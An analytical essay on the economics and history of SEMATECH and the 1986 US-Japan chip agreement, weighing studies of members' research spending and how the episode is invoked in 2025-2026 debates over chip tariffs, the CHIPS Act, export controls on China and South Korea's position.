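Under the commitment hypothesis, a consortium commits its members to paying together for research with large spillovers, meaning research that also helps rivals who have not paid for it. Without that commitment, the industry does too little of this research because every company would like someone else to pay. But companies could still stay out of SEMATECH, or leave after two years' notice, so it would have needed something to hold them, such as a subsidy or early access to new equipment. A subsidy makes sense in this case because the research benefits people outside the consortium.

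The other is the sharing hypothesis. Companies that would otherwise do the same work separately, such as testing a new machine, can do it once, share the results and spend less. Irwin and Klenow argue that this doesn't justify a subsidy, because the savings should be enough to make companies cooperate without one.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about research spending. Irwin and Klenow write a member's "effective" research, the amount that actually adds to its knowledge, as

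*RE* = *RI* + (1 + *λ*) × *θ* × *RS*

where *RI* is the company's own research, *RS* is the total of all members' dues, and *λ* is the government's match, which is 1 when it adds a dollar for every dollar of dues. The term *θ* measures how useful a dollar of SEMATECH's research is to the company, compared with a dollar of its own.

Suppose there are 14 equal members, each paying 1 percent of its sales. Their dues add up to 14 percent of one member's sales, and the government's match doubles that to 28 percent. If *θ* is 0.1, SEMATECH gives each member the equivalent of research worth 2.8 percent of its sales. The member can cut its own research by that much and, after paying its dues, have the same knowledge while spending less, by 1.8 percent of sales. Under the commitment hypothesis, spending could rise by as much as the dues, or 1 percent of sales.

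### What Irwin and Klenow found

Irwin and Klenow used the 1970 to 1993 accounts of 71 American companies that a financial database classed as mainly semiconductor businesses. Only 6 of SEMATECH's 14 members were among them: AMD, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. Large members with other main businesses, such as IBM, AT&T and Hewlett-Packard, were missing.

They compared research spending as a share of sales between members and non-members, controlling for lasting differences between companies, conditions in each year, a company's age, and its research spending the year before. They estimated that SEMATECH lowered members' research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percent of sales, and took 1.4 percent as a rough middle figure. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so 1.4 percent was about $300 million. All 71 companies together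 spent $3.2 billion on research, so SEMATECH would have reduced the total by about 9 percent.

SEMATECH members' research spending fell relative to non-members'. In the raw figures, it rose from 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards, while non-members' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

Lower spending can mean efficiency, so the libertarian magazine Reason was mistaken to present the result, in *No Thanks For Sharing*, as a rebuttal of GAO's praise for SEMATECH. If members learned as much as before, they got the same research for $300 million a year less while Washington paid $100 million, a net saving of about $200 million. Irwin and Klenow themselves call the reduction efficient under the sharing hypothesis, but they object to the subsidy, which under that hypothesis paid companies to do something already in their interest.

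The study cannot show whether members learned as much as before. Productivity would have been the natural test, but output per worker varied so much from year to year that Irwin and Klenow call those results "uninformative". They found no clear effect on investment. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales relative to non-members', which Irwin and Klenow consider broadly consistent with savings on research. But that increase is several times the 1.4 percent that members supposedly saved, which suggests that members were pulling ahead for other reasons too. Those reasons could also have affected their research spending.

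### Flamm and Wang's objections

Flamm and Wang think the argument is flawed regardless of the data, because one cannot infer companies' motives from a fall in their research spending. In the standard economic models, companies that coordinate their research do more of it when spillovers are large and less when spillovers are small, so a fall is compatible with commitment.

Research spending can also rise when companies share research. Irwin and Klenow's formula treats SEMATECH's research as a substitute for a company's own, but it may be a complement that makes further research worthwhile. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of preliminary research before starting their own $50 million research projects, each of which would bring in $100 million (the figures are invented). Alone, each company would spend $110 million to bring in $100 million, so neither starts. If they split the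 preliminary work, each spends $80 million to bring in $100 million, so both go ahead. The industry's research spending rises from nothing to $160 million, even though the companies shared the work only to avoid duplication.

Flamm and Wang add that savings from sharing raise profits, which may attract new companies with research budgets of their own. Research across the industry might then fall by less than the members' figures imply.

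Flamm and Wang also reject the claim that sharing can never justify a subsidy. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that an inventor may earn less than an invention is worth to society even if nobody copies it, because the inventor usually cannot charge each user as much as that user would pay. In that case, too little research takes place even without spillovers. This refutes the general claim, but it doesn't show that SEMATECH's research deserved a subsidy. Flamm and Wang acknowledge that companies racing for a patent can also do too much research.

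Flamm and Wang's criticism of the data is more damaging. Of the 71 companies, 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Only 11 were broad-line chipmakers, and six of those were the SEMATECH members, leaving five similar companies to compare them with. Irwin and Klenow had also switched the labels on their results for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets, and misplaced a decimal point. One estimate of the effect on research as a share of sales, printed as a fall of 1.04 points, should have been 0.01, or practically nothing. Flamm and Wang did reproduce a fall of 1.53 points when they gave more weight to companies with more assets, so the finding for that period depends on that weighting.

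Flamm and Wang then made their own estimates. A company's research budget depends partly on last year's, so the effect of membership builds up over time. If membership lowers research spending by *s* percentage points of sales in the first year, and a fraction *r* of any change carries over to the next, the long-run effect is *s* / (1 − *r*). When they kept only the companies in the original data that made or designed integrated circuits, and gave more weight to larger ones, *s* was 1.2 and *r* was 0.36, so the long-run fall was about 1.9 percent of sales.

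Adding 46 companies and extending the period to 1998 made the answer less clear. The weighted estimates of the long-run fall in members' research spending then ranged from 4.0 to 8.7 percent of sales, depending on which types of company were included. The highest figure is hard to believe, since members had been spending only about 11 percent of sales on research. Without the weights, the estimate for broad-line chipmakers was a rise. Another method, meant to remove a known bias in such calculations, left margins of error too wide to rule out no long-run effect.

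Flamm and Wang conclude that SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' research "somewhat", but they have reservations about even that. In his talk at the National Research Council's symposium, Flamm put the effect at about zero. He also asked whether members recorded their SEMATECH dues as research. If some did not, part of the measured fall was just money moved to another line in the accounts. Since dues could be as much as 1 percent of sales, this could explain a good deal of a 1.4-point fall.

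Members' research spending probably did not rise much and may have fallen. The figure of $300 million a year is too uncertain to support an argument for or against the consortium.

### Returns to members, and the auditors' verdict

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, calculated a private rate of return, which compares what members gained with what they put in, for a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. This comes closer to measuring the value of the research than a study of spending can. But a sample of completed projects can miss failures and work still under way. As Flamm and Wang point out, the estimate also leaves out the effect on members' own research and any return to society. A private return excludes benefits to non-members, suppliers and computer buyers, which are the usual argument for public money.

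Members gave GAO mixed reports in 1992. Six said they were breaking even or doing better. AT&T and Texas Instruments said they had broken even or come out ahead in 1991 for the first time. Harris and LSI Logic said they had not received the returns they expected, three others gave no overall answer, and Micron did not reply. Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200–300 million through better yields and more efficient production.

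Share prices offer some evidence on who else gained. Flamm and Wang describe a dissertation by John Horrigan on how the stock market reacted to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Shares in members that also built computers or other systems, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, rose strongly. Shares in pure chipmakers such as Intel and AMD hardly moved, and non-members seem to have gained a little. Investors can misjudge technical news, but these results raise doubts about Irwin and Klenow's comparison, because their sample left out the members that seem to have gained most and their comparison group may itself have benefited from SEMATECH.

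GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (September 1992) concluded that SEMATECH had shown that such a consortium "can help improve a U.S. industry's technological position". GAO based this on technical milestones, the quality of SEMATECH's management, and interviews. Executives at 23 of 26 equipment and materials suppliers said their relations with SEMATECH's members had improved. Ten chipmakers outside the consortium reported slight benefits at most, though five of them thought SEMATECH was improving the industry's competitive position at least moderately.

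This is good evidence that SEMATECH was well run and useful to suppliers, many of whom hoped for its contracts. GAO did not estimate what the industry would have achieved without SEMATECH, or whether the results were worth $100 million a year. GAO had written in its July report that SEMATECH's contribution to the industry's steadier market share was "not clear". It also criticised the original mission as too ambitious for the budget, and noted that nobody had set criteria for ending the federal grant.

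Flamm and Wang put the most trust in the fact that members kept paying after the grant ended, and paid more than before. Moore noted that most of the large founders stayed, though almost no new American companies joined. The continued payments are strong evidence that SEMATECH was worth its dues to the companies that stayed, but they also raise the question of why taxpayers had covered half the cost for so long. The lawyer Clark McFadden, who chaired the symposium session, thought the consortium would probably not have formed without the government, because federal involvement made companies feel they could not risk being left out. Mowery accepted that federal money had helped to start SEMATECH, but asked whether a shorter grant or a long-term loan would have worked as well as eight or nine years of grants, which none of the studies tested.

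## What is claimed about the episode in today's debates over chips and AI

### Did Washington rescue the American chip industry?

In 1986 American chipmakers were losing money and market share to Japan, but by 1993 they again had the largest share of world sales. People who credit the government with the recovery disagree about which policy caused it. *What Trump Got Right About Reagan and Tariffs*, in the magazine Compact, describes a two-step strategy in which James Baker's Treasury first drove down the dollar through the Plaza Accord, a 1985 agreement among five governments, and the 1986 chip agreement followed. Goldberg, Juhasz, Lane and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*. They conclude that government support, mostly subsidies, has been "vital for the industry's growth" around the world.

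By contrast, the Bush Center's *The Do's and Don'ts of industrial policy* says that neither the market-share target nor SEMATECH had lasting success.

Irwin accuses people who credit the agreement of "post hoc, ergo propter hoc" reasoning, which means assuming that one thing caused another because it came first. He thinks American companies were right to move from memory chips to microprocessors and chips designed for a particular use, and that the agreement "had little to do with this".

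The dates support him. Intel and most of the others stopped making DRAMs during the 1985 slump, before the agreement. Intel released its 386 processor that October and, unlike with earlier processors, did not let rival chipmakers produce it. The price floors never covered microprocessors. When computer sales boomed in the late 1980s, Intel was selling a processor that every maker of IBM-compatible computers needed.

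The dollar's fall also mattered. It dropped from about 240 yen in September 1985 to about 120 at the end of 1987, so the cost of making a 480-yen chip rose from $2 to $4. No Japanese manager could have cut costs fast enough to offset that. This supports Compact's version of the claim, since governments pushed the dollar down on purpose, but a weaker dollar helped every American exporter, so it doesn't support a policy aimed at chips.

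Korean competition explains less of the American recovery than people sometimes suppose. Korean firms took DRAM sales from Japan, which helped the United States overtake Japan in the rankings. That did not itself increase American sales, and Micron had to compete with Samsung too.

Still, Irwin shows only that the case for the agreement is unproven, because he doesn't estimate what would have happened to American chipmakers without it. The best reply to him is that companies need money to change their products, and the price floor on EPROMs may have given Intel and AMD some of that money while they moved into microprocessors. Goldberg and colleagues also suggest, based on their model, that a company's experience with one chip lowers its costs on others, so protection in memory might have helped American companies with other chips.

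That second point has limits. According to the same model, learning crosses borders, so foreign rivals would have shared the benefit. The model is also based on foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs and barely existed as a business in 1986. Irwin and Klenow's 1994 study of DRAMs found that experience carried over only weakly even from one generation of memory chip to the next.

The rescue claim is most believable for Micron. It had few products other than DRAMs to rely on, and it grew quickly while the price floors were in force, though the boom in demand also helped. Its survival as an American memory producer is a real result, but a much smaller one than saving the industry. Washington now subsidises its plant in New York.

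### Are Reagan's tariffs a precedent for chip tariffs now?

In October 2025 the government of Ontario ran an advertisement on American television that used clips of Reagan warning about tariffs. Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the advertisement, which he called fraudulent, according to the Reuters story in ThePrint, *Reagan 1987 address was defence of free but fair trade* (2025). He also insisted that Reagan had loved tariffs.

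A CNN analysis in CP24's *Read excerpts from Reagan's 1987 speech on tariffs* (2025) confirmed that Ontario's clips of Reagan were genuine. Ontario rearranged them and left out the occasion for the speech. Reagan gave the radio address on April 25, 1987, eight days after imposing the tariffs on Japan, partly to defend them. In the full text, published by the Reagan Library (1987), he calls Japanese semiconductors "a special case" and says there was "clear evidence" that Japanese companies had violated the agreement.

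Trump's version leaves out most of the address. Reagan said he was "loath" to impose tariffs and wanted to lift these as soon as he could. He then described how protected industries stop innovating, other countries retaliate, and people lose their jobs. He cited the view that the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 had deepened the Depression. CP24 points out that Trump has said the Depression would never have happened if the country had kept its tariffs.

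Neither side made much of Reagan's practical purpose. Congress was considering a bill that would have restricted his choices in trade disputes, and he told listeners he might need their help to stop it. He was defending both free trade and a president's freedom to decide when to depart from it. Reagan also didn't mention that he had imposed more than half of the tariffs, by value of trade, to punish Japan for slow progress towards a market-share figure that both governments were keeping secret.

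Reagan's tariffs are a precedent for using tariffs to penalize a broken trade agreement. The chip tariff now in force has a different purpose. Trump's proclamation of January 14, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security and doesn't require a broken agreement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September, in The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), that companies that produce in the United States would not pay a planned wider tariff, and that others should expect to.

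| | 1987 tariffs | Chip tariff, January 2026 | Tariffs proposed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 301 (unfair trade) | Section 232 (national security) | Section 301 (unfair trade) |
| Rate | 100% | 25% | Ceilings of 10% to 35% |
| Goods | Japanese computers, televisions and power tools | A few advanced processors | Goods from 14 economies, chips excluded |
| Aim | Make Japan keep the 1986 agreement | Bring chip production to the United States | Counter foreign "excess capacity" |
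| Status in early December 2026 | Lifted between 1987 and 1991 | In force | Not in effect |

Supply Chain Dive reported that the 25 percent tariff covers chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, lists seven exceptions, including repairs, research, consumer electronics and, most importantly, data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, counts $143.2 billion of computers that entered the country in the first half of 2026 with almost no tariff paid. That is more than 450 times the $300 million in trade that Reagan's tariffs affected, before adjusting for inflation.

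The data-centre exception has a parallel in 1987, when officials left chips off the tariff list because American computer makers would have had to pay. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for technology companies, estimates that ending the exception would cost $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. Its members would be paying the tariff, so the estimate deserves some suspicion. But the association is right that higher chip prices would hurt American buyers, as they hurt computer makers in 1988. The Commerce Department was due to give the president a review of the exception by July 1 and had not published one by late August. In early December Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300 percent on companies that do not build factories in the United States, according to Lee Min-hyung (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*.

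The tariffs that the US Trade Representative proposed in November are a closer match for 1987. In its finding on South Korea, the office objects that two companies, evidently Samsung and SK hynix, hold more than 70 percent of the world DRAM market. Yet Ahn (2026), in the South Korean newspaper *ETNews*, reports that chips are exempt from the proposed tariffs because Section 232 already covers them. As in 1987, a complaint about memory chips would lead to tariffs on other goods. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) puts the draft ceiling for South Korea at 15 percent. But Washington now objects to South Korea's capacity itself, not to a breach of a chip agreement as it did with Japan in 1987.

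The price floor, the part of the 1986 agreement that cost American buyers most, is also returning, this time for raw materials. *Presidential Action Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes a plan to negotiate price floors for critical minerals. If those floors work, manufacturers that use the minerals will pay more for them, as computer makers did for chips after 1986.

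### Is SEMATECH the model for public chip research?

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 created a National Semiconductor Technology Center for joint research. In *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommended SEMATECH as the model for the new center. CSIS singled out SEMATECH's roadmaps, which set out what technologies the industry would need and when, and its success in getting chipmakers and equipment suppliers to agree on performance targets.

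That advice draws on the right part of SEMATECH's record, since the work with suppliers is what members and suppliers valued. Such work is still needed. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes US-JOINT, in which 12 American and Japanese equipment and materials companies are developing ways to package chips together.

SEMATECH is a precedent for only a small part of the CHIPS Act. Cytera puts the act's budget at $59 billion and says two-thirds went to grants and loan guarantees for factories. SEMATECH received about $850 million in federal money and never paid for its members' factories. It also admitted only American-owned companies at first, whereas the CHIPS Act has subsidised Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung to build in the United States. The act's supporters want chips made in the country, whoever owns the plant. Scissors (2025), in *Does the CHIPS and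 Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?*, counts protection against broken supply chains as a new benefit of industrial policy, to be weighed against its old costs of waste and corruption. None of the studies of SEMATECH measured a benefit of this kind.

The Biden administration set up a nonprofit called Natcast to run the research centre. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took back control of up to $7.4 billion meant for the centre, arguing that the previous administration had created Natcast unlawfully, and gave the job to a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This happened too early to show whether Natcast's members would keep paying without federal money, as SEMATECH's did, so the comparison remains largely untested.

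Washington has since moved towards backing individual companies. In July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent worth $874 million with seven companies, including up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries to work on optical data links and up to $140 million for Multibeam to develop equipment that stacks and connects chips. Cytera welcomes this as support for work on bottlenecks in AI computing. SEMATECH also funded suppliers, but the chipmakers that would use the machines helped choose the projects, and even then GCA found too few buyers. Officials choosing on their own would seem more likely to fund suppliers with too few buyers.

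The government's stake in Intel resembles SEMATECH even less. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. SEMATECH gave the government no shares, and its research was open to 14 competing companies. As a shareholder, the government gains when Intel takes business from other chipmakers, including ones the government has subsidised.

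Few people have proposed a SEMATECH for AI or AI safety. Advocates of joint AI research more often cite CERN, the European physics laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI and Tech Industrial Policy* discusses the 1980s, but it argues that the technology industry became more closely tied to national security under Reagan and that the CHIPS Act continues this pattern.

How well SEMATECH's approach would suit AI companies depends on whether they have a problem they can solve together without giving away their products. Chipmakers had such a problem with their equipment, which they all bought from outside suppliers. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent seems to be testing models for dangerous abilities and keeping them contained during those tests. Each company would otherwise do much of the same work, and an accident at one could bring regulation or public anger on all of them. Research on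 making models follow instructions is harder to share, because a model that follows instructions better is also a better product. AI safety also has no measure of progress that everyone accepts, whereas SEMATECH could use the width of a line on a chip.

### Did the agreement ruin Japan, and is China next?

In April 2023 Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, told his Japanese counterpart that the United States had once brutally suppressed Japan's chip industry and was now using the same methods on China. He was urging Japan not to join American export controls. His argument holds only if the US–Japan chip agreement caused the decline of Japan's chip industry and American policy towards China is the same kind of policy.

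Japan's government accepts part of the first premise. A 2021 strategy paper from its economy ministry, the successor to MITI, showed Japan's share of world chip sales falling from about 50 percent in 1988 to 10 percent in 2019. The ministry listed trade friction with the United States among the causes. It also listed Japanese companies missing the split between chip design and manufacturing, a shortage of advanced digital customers at home, research projects closed to foreigners, and weak investment while South Korea, Taiwan and China backed their own producers.

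The timing fits poorly with Qin's account. Japan's share peaked two years after the agreement, when its producers were making record profits on DRAMs, and most of the fall came after the price floors ended in 1991.

The market-share target cannot explain much of the Japanese companies' decline. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market rose by about 12 percentage points between 1986 and the end of 1992, when Japan was buying between a third and two-fifths of the world's chips. Even if the target caused the whole rise, it reduced Japanese companies' share of world sales by only 4 or 5 of the 40 percentage points they eventually lost.

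The price floors may have done more harm, by holding back new Japanese factories and encouraging Samsung. But Samsung had already produced a 64K DRAM in 1983, so the agreement only sped up the rise of an existing rival. The strong yen also hurt Japanese exporters, and Compact's account of a deliberate dollar policy partly supports Qin's argument. None of this explains why Japanese companies did so little in microprocessors, or why Elpida, which had combined the DRAM businesses of NEC and Hitachi, went bankrupt as late as 2012, after which Micron bought what was left.

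His second premise is weaker. In 1986 Washington wanted Japan to charge more for its chips and buy more American ones. It did not try to stop Japanese companies from making the most advanced chips, and they went on buying American equipment. The controls on China are meant to keep it from getting advanced chips and the machines that make them.

Japan also had little choice about signing, because it sold a great deal to American customers and relied on the American military for its defence. China can retaliate, and did so in October 2025 by announcing restrictions on exports of critical minerals. It suspended them after reaching a truce with the United States, which also suspended a rule extending its export controls to companies at least half owned by companies already on its lists. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that the US suspension now runs until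 January 10, 2027.

South Korea may be the closest parallel today to Japan in the 1980s, as an ally that depends on American protection and dominates the DRAM market. SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two memory plants in New York, partly with earnings from a factory in Dalian, China. Lee Min-hyung reports that Solidigm dropped the plan after Washington held back licences to ship more American equipment to Dalian. James Jungbok Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that the United States is imposing heavy costs on companies whose investment it needs. He notes that China's state-run Global Times quickly used the dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Japan had to raise its prices in 1986, which made its chipmakers money, whereas South Korea faces tariffs if its companies do not build in America and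 export controls that make it harder for them to pay for new plants there.
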